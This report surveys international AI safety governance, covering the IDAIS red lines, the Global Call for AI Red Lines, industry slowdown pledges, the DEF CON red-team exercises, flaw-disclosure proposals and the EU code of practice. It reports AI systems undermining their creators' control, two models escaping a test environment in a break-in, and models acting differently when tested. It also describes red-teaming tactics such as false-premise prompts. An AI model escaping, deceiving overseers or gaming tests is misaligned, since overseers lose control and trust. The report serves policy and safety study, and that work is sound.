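The Venice statement has the most detail on how an agreement might work. The scientists wanted national safety authorities to join an international body, which would make sure states adopted a minimum set of measures such as registering models. Developers would have to show their own governments that a model would not cross a red line. They would test for early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model may be nearing a red line. Above those thresholds, a state could require independent experts to approve a "safety case", a documented argument that the design makes harm unlikely, before the developer trained the model further or released it.

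The scientists in Venice also asked for research on how states could check one another's claims, perhaps using features built into AI chips. This research is the closest parallel to the seismic stations of 1962. The United States and China are unlikely to accept limits on AI if neither can tell whether the other is obeying them, and scientists can work on verification before any negotiation starts.

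The discussion in Shanghai focused on deception. The signatories said that some existing AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

There is little evidence of what officials did in response to the dialogues. After the Beijing meeting, the organisers wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm". They did not name an official, a ministry or anything the officials had agreed to do. The enthusiasm is weak evidence of action, since officials often express it when they meet famous visitors. The dialogues also seem to have reached the Chinese government more than the American one. Two of the four ended in meetings with senior Chinese officials, whereas IDAIS names no serving American official among the participants.

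### The five red lines

The scientists in Beijing wanted to rule out five things, which they set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

1. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
2. No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
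3. No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

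The scientists described the list as incomplete and expected to add to it. To enforce it, they wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or ability. Countries would adopt matching rules, and a country's companies could sell abroad only if its rules passed an international audit. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the lines. The scientists also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

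Three of the five lines concern what a system can do, even if it never does it. That makes them strict, but it also means a tester could look for a violation before any harm occurred. The difficulty is that somebody would have to turn words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" into numbers. The scientists knew this and asked for methods of measurement before systems came close to crossing the lines.

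The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why those numbers matter. Two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment and acted on their own, so the fourth red line seems to apply. But nobody has agreed how much financial loss counts as serious, or what harm would be equivalent, so it is impossible to say whether the models crossed that line.

The first line has a different weakness. That same month, employees of the leading companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research. A company that tells an AI system to design its successor has approved the work and could say its staff are helping, so it could claim to respect the line while doing much of what worried the scientists.

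### A deadline at the end of 2026

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened its 80th session, over 200 prominent people and 70 organisations published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both non-profits, manage the campaign. Its supporters later grew to more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

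The supporters include Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law. Z.ai signed as a company, but the call is addressed to governments, so signing commits a company to very little. By June 2026, Z.ai had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

The scientists in Beijing endorsed particular red lines, but the campaigners only gave examples, such as banning AI from launching nuclear weapons or impersonating humans without disclosure, and left the choice to scientists and diplomats. Leaving the choice open probably made it easier to collect signatures. It also meant that no government had to accept or reject a specific prohibition.

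The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because even rival states want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. They cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments agreed on during the Cold War, and the landmine ban, which smaller countries and campaigners won without the largest military powers. The landmine ban is a less encouraging example for AI because a country that gives up landmines makes its own territory safer whatever the United States does, while red lines on frontier AI would achieve little if the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, stayed out. The landmine campaign also took five years, from 1992 to 1997, while the AI campaign allowed about fifteen months.

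The organisers suggested several steps towards the deadline, which make it possible to judge the campaign by its own plan.

| Suggested step | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A group of willing countries promotes red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS | Leaders of more than 27 countries signed a call for control of frontier AI in September, but left any thresholds to a possible future institution |
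| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on clear, verifiable red lines | The panel published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control in September |
| Governments endorse the first red lines in New Delhi in February | The summit declaration did not mention AI safety |
| The UN Global Dialogue in July produces a document that defines red lines | The organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations in September |
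| A UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement leads to treaty talks by the end of the year | No such talks had begun |

Shortly before the New Delhi summit, even Bengio, who supports red lines, said he did not expect it to produce treaties, though he thought such events helped governments coordinate informally, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

The September statement came closest to success. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched it at the UN, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose leaders or senior officials endorsed it. The United States and China are not on that list, and the statement only asked states to "explore"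 creating an international institution.

Three days later the campaign's organisers and AI Safety Connect, a group that arranges meetings between governments and AI companies, responded with the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They recalled the deadline but asked for something narrower. They wanted governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, until developers can do it safely. Companies currently set and judge their own limits, and the signatories wanted a common threshold that independent experts would verify. They also asked for auditors who could choose what to test and publish what they found. Compliance with these requests would be easier to check than compliance with the original call because they concern one activity and specify who should do the checking.

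Senior UN officials have supported the general idea but not the timetable. On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 23 November, the secretary-general, António Guterres, told a special summit on AI safety in Barbados that states should develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). His deadline would fall nearly a year after the campaign's.

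The campaign will almost certainly miss its target, and so far it has reached only the second step of the scale, a document. The organisers spoke with diplomats from over twenty countries and held six workshops in six months. They report that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety, came up "independently" at every workshop. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the same campaign organised all the workshops, and people who accept an invitation to discuss red lines have probably read much of the same material.

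### Did governments use the scientists' ideas?

Several people who signed IDAIS statements also work for governments or help write rules. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned. One Venice signatory directs Singapore's AI safety institute, another is a senior official at IMDA, and a third chairs the European committee that writes technical standards for AI. Fu Ying, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Ideas from the dialogues could easily have reached officials through them. But organisers choose participants who already share their concerns, so a later policy that matches a statement may reflect views the participant held before the dialogues.

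Shared wording can be better evidence, and it is easy to trace among the scientists and campaigners themselves. Both the scientists in Venice and the organisers of the Global Call referred to the Beijing red lines.

In China, the dialogues most plausibly influenced the risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets red lines that models must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, which included early-warning thresholds, and the laboratory helped host the Shanghai dialogue the same month it published the framework. But the laboratory could have borrowed the design from Google DeepMind, which had published a framework with early-warning tests in May 2024, four months before the Venice meeting. The Shanghai framework also does not bind any Chinese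 company.

The United States and China have accepted one clear red line at the highest level. In November 2024, their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That rule was not on the list the scientists in Beijing had published eight months earlier.

The presidents returned to AI in 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping met three times. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's account of the talks included a promise of closer cooperation on AI, and Chinese state media said Xi had called for AI to remain under human control.

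The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). When CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the talks, the White House had not yet released its own account. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

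The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Under the four-part test, the announcement names only the two parties. Trump had said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The same week, his Commerce Department tightened controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres, CNA reported.

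The evidence does not show that the two presidents were following the scientists who had met in Beijing 32 months earlier. China's government had already called for AI to stay under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, about two weeks before the scientists first met. Trump had more immediate reasons to change his tone, including the break-in at Hugging Face, warnings from the heads of AI companies and a series of technology outages in the United States. The case for the scientists' influence would be stronger if the two governments published a text that banned, say, self-replication, or if a negotiator described using the Venice proposals on verification.

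### The Singapore Consensus

Many of the same scientists have worked on the Singapore Consensus. All four conveners of IDAIS sit on its 14-member steering committee, and at least four other members have taken part in the dialogues. But the Consensus is a research agenda that lists problems scientists should study and leaves it to governments to decide what to forbid.

This makes agreement much easier. Bengio and colleagues argue that rivals lose little or nothing by deciding where safety research should go and sharing much of what it finds. The contributors to the 2026 edition include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, three companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments. They all contributed as individuals, so their employers are not committed to anything.

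Singapore gathered the contributors again in May 2026 and published the revised agenda in July. The first edition had three parts: assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems after release. The second adds a fourth, on preparing society for failures and misuse, because prevention has not been enough. Bengio and colleagues also give more attention to open-weight models, which they estimate are three to twelve months behind the best closed ones, and to models that behave differently when they detect a test. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, including that agents should have only the access they need and that people should be able to interrupt them.

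The organisers want the agenda to increase investment in safety research by governments and companies, but there is no clear sign yet that it has. Good evidence would be a call for grant applications that cited the Consensus, or a laboratory saying that the Consensus led it to start work on one of the agenda's problems. A match between the agenda and a company's research would prove little, because the 2025 edition drew on existing agendas from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companion report on agents draws on developers' current practices.

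The host government, at least, has followed through. At a discussion during the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, named updating the Consensus as a priority for the next year, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The new edition appeared five months later. IDAIS gave funders an easier target to check, a third of research spending, but no major developer appears to have said it meets that target.

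### The company heads who asked for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies should slow improvements to their models when safeguards cannot keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the heads of the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was slightly more cautious, writing that the direction was correct but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

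Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. In 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down, because models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception, so researchers had less to learn from studying them. He now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially if researchers used the time well, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

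The press accounts do not cite any summit, partnership or dialogue as a cause of these statements. Amodei's main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier that week, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all attended the 2017 Asilomar meeting, but nine years of competition followed.

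There is a clearer link to *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July. Its signatories, eventually 1,386 of them, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. Amodei signed it, then used nearly the same phrase as the title of his essay, and Altman repeated the phrase when he agreed. The employees had not needed a convening to organise the statement, and they had an advantage that most conveners lack, because the companies depend on them and some had begun to resign publicly.

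The employees' statement was one in a series about slowing AI development. In early June, Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development. In July, Hassabis proposed an industry standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Altman did not sign the employees' statement, but on the day it appeared he said companies might have to pace themselves. He added that they would need to do so without appearing to collude, as The Straits Times reported in *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

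Altman's concern is a good argument for a government to convene the companies. Competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing among themselves to delay their products, but a government could set the terms. The heads of Nvidia and Meta, however, prefer to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, although Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' statement. When Trump brought company leaders together at the end of September, they signed an accord that was mainly about policing themselves.

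In the most specific promise of 12 September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, regardless of what its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. If the companies let the evaluators publish unwelcome findings, these commitments could be put into practice and checked, unlike the promises companies made in Seoul.

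## Security practitioners: the DEF CON exercise and the reporting of AI flaws

Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access in September 2026, but the companies choose whom to let in. Hackers who look for flaws in ordinary software seldom wait for an invitation. Over about three decades, they and the software companies have worked out a routine in which the finder reports a flaw privately, the company gets time to fix it, and the public learns of it later. Since 2023, security practitioners have tried to extend this routine to AI, beginning with a mass public exercise at DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas.

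### The exercise of August 2023

AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, and the non-profits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the Generative Red Team Challenge. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied eight language models. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models over two and a half days.

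Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 tasks as they could. The organisers based the tasks on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles. The tasks included getting a model to make an arithmetic error, invent a place, reveal a hidden credit card number, and describe one group of people as less valuable than another. The platform did not show which company had built the model.

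When participants thought they had completed a task, they submitted the conversation, and judges awarded points for successful attempts. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 6,384 submissions, 2,702 of them successful. The slides give the success rate as 45.39%, but these totals work out at 42.3%. The three top scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

The judges sometimes disagreed about what counted as a failure. One participant got a model to rank doctors above other professions. Some judges thought the model was only describing the profession's value to society, while Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence thought it was calling some people more valuable than others, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*.

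### What the report found

The organisers published their report in 2024. It found that the chatbots were fairly hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into factual errors. ITPro Today gave these success rates:

| What participants tried to get from the model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 76% |
| Invented places | 61% |
| False information about the law | 45% |
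| Different treatment of majority and minority groups through overcorrection | 40% |
| A claim that one group of people is less valuable | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

The rates are only a rough guide. ITPro Today gives 2,702 as the number of submissions, but the slides give it as the number accepted, so it is unclear what total the percentages are based on. Participants also chose which conversations to submit, so the figures do not show how often an ordinary user would encounter these errors.

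The more useful finding was that asking a question containing a false assumption worked much better than a well-known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions, which failed all 580 times. The models tended to accept the assumption and add further falsehoods. Ordinary users ask such questions by accident, so Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what people already believe.

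### What changed afterwards

Soon after the event, Mislove (2023), an official in the White House science office, wrote that the organisers would give the data to the companies so they could improve their models. Neither his account nor AI Village's later one identifies a flaw that a company fixed as a result. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, the organisers conceded that the 2023 exercise had not uncovered unknown flaws or shown how to improve the models. They added that the findings from their first two exercises were in formats companies found hard to use at scale.

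Some companies may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But it was hard for outsiders to demand fixes, because the report did not break down the results by company. The closest thing to a public response from the industry is that staff of Cohere and Google helped write the report. On the five-step scale, the 2023 exercise produced a document and a large set of conversations that researchers can reuse.

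Singapore's government took up the format. In late 2024, IMDA ran a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence, one of the DEF CON organisers, which makes the link between the two exercises fairly convincing. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) presents the challenge as support for the joint testing by government safety institutes.

The link to American policy is weaker. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most advanced models to red-team them and report the results. But in July, before the exercise, companies had already promised the White House that they would do red-teaming.

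### The 2024 exercise and its flaw reports

AI Village designed its second exercise, in August 2024, to find out whether hackers could write reports that a developer could act on. The only target was OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize fund. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* puts the payout slightly higher, at $7,850 to 48 people.

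The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits stated in the model card, a document describing what the model is for and how well it performs. A participant had to show that the model systematically contradicted its card and that the contradiction mattered. One bad answer proves little, because language models give varying answers to the same question. The software recorded every prompt and reply, which stopped people from reporting only the failures.

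Staff of the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, which worked on OLMo's safety programme, judged the reports in the same room. They returned most reports at the first stage, usually because they showed a single instance of a known type of failure. During the first day the judges introduced a $50 award for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Participants then began to mass-produce small variations on the same kinds of trick, so at the end of that day the judges stopped paying $50 for attempts to get round the safeguards.

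One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single examples. The $50 awards helped him, but he was frustrated again when the judges stopped paying them for the tricks he relied on. After several discussions with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early small awards.

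Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. According to the model card, OLMo supported all common uses, so the judges changed the card to rule out legal advice. While reviewing reports, they also discovered that they had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than they had intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it only instructed OLMo to refuse, so OLMo could still comply.

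In this small example of adoption, a developer changed its own document in response to outsiders' reports, and anyone can compare the versions before and after. The change about legal advice was modest, though, because another Allen Institute document that participants had not seen already excluded that use. McGregor and colleagues say the new wording substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat two known cases in which lawyers filed invented case law. That seems optimistic, since those lawyers had used other companies' chatbots, and a warning in a model card helps only people who read it.

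### Publicity, rigour and who sets the rules

Some of the sharpest criticism came from DEF CON itself, whose 2024 almanack has a chapter titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". It argues that many impressive hacks have not made AI systems secure. The 2023 event is open to this complaint. About 2,500 people queued on the first morning, the head of the White House science office tried the tasks, and nobody had much time to investigate anything. Comparing the two exercises, CSET (2024), a Georgetown University research centre, called the second "less flashy and more procedural" and considered it a step in the right direction.

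The organisers of the 2023 exercise defended its size. Chowdhury argued that a public event brings in a wider range of people than a professional team does. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that a company cannot do red-teaming on that scale internally. These are good arguments for involving the public, particularly in judging bias or errors in other languages. They justify the 50-minute sessions less well, because many of the same people could have taken part over several weeks.

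Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village and helped run both exercises, came to agree with much of the criticism. He wrote in the almanack that public red-teaming of a model is impossible while the documents describing its purpose are fragmented and the tests behind them are inadequate. He wants permanent disclosure programmes that pay for good reports, like those software companies run. AI Village's third exercise, planned for DEF CON in August 2025, moved in this direction by offering rewards to people who found errors or gaps in the tests used to judge models.

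Critics can also object that the companies had too much control. In 2023 the White House had to persuade them to take part, and questions such as which company's model performed worst seemed likely to stay off limits. Cattell told CyberScoop that the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like". Chowdhury said Humane Intelligence had designed the tasks in equal partnership with the companies, the White House and civil society. All the partners received the report for review before publication.

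The report's writers replied that they had done their analysis independently, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). They also pointed out that some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete systems with extra safeguards, so a ranking could have misled readers. The organisers could still have published the results by company and explained those differences, but they left out the names, so no company had to answer for its own model.

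The developer had even more formal power in the 2024 exercise, because its staff judged complaints about their own model and changed the criteria partway through. To balance this, the organisers had volunteers help participants argue their case. They also published the changes to the model card, so outsiders could see what had changed as a result of the reports.

### The workshop of October 2024

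On 28 October 2024, Humane Intelligence and researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton held an online workshop on third-party evaluation, which is testing by people the developer neither employs nor contracts. The speakers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Hugging Face, the US government's cybersecurity agency and two bug-bounty platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, through which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

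Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that in ordinary security testing he knew whom to tell about a weakness and when, but with AI he mostly wrote a research paper and put it online. If other companies had built the flawed model into their products, it was unclear which of them he should warn. Many speakers agreed on the need for legal protection, standard procedures and shared terms, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

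*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors, followed in March 2025. They included the workshop's organisers and people from HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Google and Microsoft, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The workshop probably helped gather this support, but the main ideas were older. Early in 2024, Cattell and two colleagues had published a scheme for disclosing AI flaws. That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies deter safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it.

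### A form, a legal promise and a shared channel

The summary by Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, sets out three proposals.

The first is a standard flaw report. It identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and names the policy it violates. Tags help the recipient decide how urgent the flaw is. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also state how often the bad output appears, the standard of proof hackers had to learn in 2024.

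The second is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which could be read broadly to include ordinary safety tests. Under the proposal, a company would publish rules for testers and promise not to take legal action against them without evidence that they had broken the rules. Companies should also accept reports about safety, not just security, and let people submit them anonymously. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* explains that a legal promise does not stop a company from closing a researcher's account, so some advocates want a separate "technical" safe harbour that protects access.

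The third is an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone affected. Similar models often share the same flaws, so a researcher who tells only one developer may leave its competitors' customers exposed. She also may not know which apps use the model. The center would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw private and consider companies' requests for more time.

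### An invented flaw, from discovery to notification

Suppose a pharmacist notices that a chatbot warns her against combining two common medicines in English but omits the warning in Swahili. This example and its numbers are invented to show how the proposals would work together.

1. **She checks the rules.** The developer has promised not to sue or ban testers who use their own accounts and leave other people's data alone. She can therefore run a proper test without asking permission.
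2. **She measures the flaw.** She asks 200 questions about dangerous combinations in each language. The warning is missing from 4 answers in English (2%) and 60 in Swahili (30%). She repeats the test on two other developers' chatbots, which have adopted the same rules, and finds failure rates in Swahili of 22% and 26%.
3. **She writes one report.** It gives the three models and their versions, the dates, whether she used a website or an app, her questions, the failure rates and the safety policies that the answers appear to violate. She adds that she knows of nobody who has been harmed.
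4. **She sends it to the center.** Staff there check that they can reproduce the result and notify all three developers. They also notify a pharmacy chain whose app runs on one of the models, a website that hosts another for download, and a health regulator. She had never heard of the pharmacy's app.
5. **The center sets a date for publication.** It gives the companies 60 days. Two fix the problem in that time, and the third explains why it needs another 30.
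6. **The center publishes the flaw.** Other developers can then test their own models in Swahili, and customers can see which companies responded.

The pressure on a company to repair its model comes from the publication date, since nothing in this process requires a repair. It therefore matters that someone other than the company sets the date.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Some accepted only security problems, which would exclude flaws such as a missing medical warning. The researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

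### What companies and governments had adopted by 2026

The standard report has made the most progress. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine the later questions, but the form directs anyone reporting abuse material to the proper authorities instead. Only six fields are compulsory. Reporters can then send the same report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

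Several organisations that helped develop FLARE-AI have committed to connecting their own systems to it, but as of June 2026 the public version was a demonstration, and its creators had not yet measured whether it increased reporting or led to faster repairs. It sends reports where the reporter chooses but, unlike the proposed center, does not negotiate publication dates or follow up with companies that ignore the reporter. Longpre and colleagues judged that AI was still "decades behind" ordinary software in handling such reports.

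Legal protection depends more on individual companies. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) offered its customers a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, waive some restrictive terms of service and support researchers if a third party pursues them. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, so the pharmacist would need all three developers to adopt it.

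HackerOne had spoken at the workshop, and two of its staff, Cohen and Sherrets, backed the proposals in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, so some influence is plausible. But the company had offered a similar safe harbour for ordinary security research since 2022 and could have extended it to AI anyway. Its announcement listed Anthropic as a customer but did not name any company that had adopted the new promise.

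Uptake of the older safe harbour suggests that adoption of the newer one could be slow. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 (29%) of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account had adopted the older one after about four years. Nearly a quarter of the 590 were not accepting reports.

The leading developers mostly keep their own rules for flaw reporting. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already paid for some reports before the 2025 paper, but often limited which ones qualified. OpenAI also selects outside testers for its own network and decides what to commission from them. Anthropic asks researchers to do no more than is needed to prove a vulnerability and not to disclose it without notice from the company, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. The company says it supports their right to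 publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. Such coordination is normal in software security, but it leaves the company negotiating the disclosure of its own flaws, which the proposed center would handle instead.

Governments have done more to get AI flaws reported than to protect the researchers who find them. The US cybersecurity agency and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University have begun to handle AI vulnerabilities through their existing procedures for software. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report certain serious incidents, but that duty does not protect an outsider who finds a flaw before it causes harm. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. HackerOne has asked the department to explain how this applies to AI, because tests for bias or harmful advice may not count as security research.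 The department had not done so when HackerOne launched its own safe harbour.

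## The drafting of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers to do more than report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2025 it has placed duties on every company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and nearly 1,000 participants helped shape a code of practice on how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. A public body can enforce what the participants worked out, as with the recombinant DNA rules of 1976.

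### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under Article 55, the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risks", meaning harm on a very large scale, must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

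Neither article contains much detail. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late in the negotiations, and provided for a code as well because formal technical standards would have taken too long to write. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and another group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues instead that technology companies succeeded in weakening most of the binding duties during a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023, which left important safeguards to a voluntary text.

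Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then focuses on checking whether they follow the code, while companies that don't sign must prove compliance in some other way. Signing therefore saves work and reduces legal uncertainty, but it doesn't give companies immunity, since under the drafts, following the code was not conclusive evidence of obeying the law.

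### From the first call to the final text

The European Commission's AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024. It held an online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Participants included model developers, companies that build on their models, rights holders, campaign groups and academics. They joined four working groups covering transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies.

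The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the groups and write the text. It chose them partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing, but the chairs decided what went into each draft. The code therefore did not need near-unanimous support, unlike the Asilomar principles of 2017.

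| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Public consultation closes | 427 submissions |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 22 measures, mostly in outline, and 354 responses |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | A split between compulsory and optional risks, and 336 responses |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | Three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security |

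Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, and the Commission had scheduled a fourth for late March 2025.

The chairs dropped a plan to attach performance indicators to the code's measures, which would have made the code easier to check. The plan appeared in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). If a model had a certain dangerous capability, for example, the company would need particular safeguards, and the indicators would help to show whether those were good enough. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no indicators, and the chairs told participants not to expect any in the final version. They tightened the reporting commitments instead, so the AI Office would receive more information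 but have fewer fixed standards for judging it.

The chairs had a draft to discuss within two months of the opening meeting. The final text came out ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 and about three weeks before the duties began. This was still fast compared with the technical standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts that those standards ran so late that legislators postponed the rules for such systems.

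### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Participants fought over the list of systemic risks because it determines what a company must test for. In the second draft, the chairs divided the risks into a main list and a set of additional risks. Companies had to identify and reduce the risks on the main list, which included nuclear risks, loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". They only had to consider the additional risks, which included many threats to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment.

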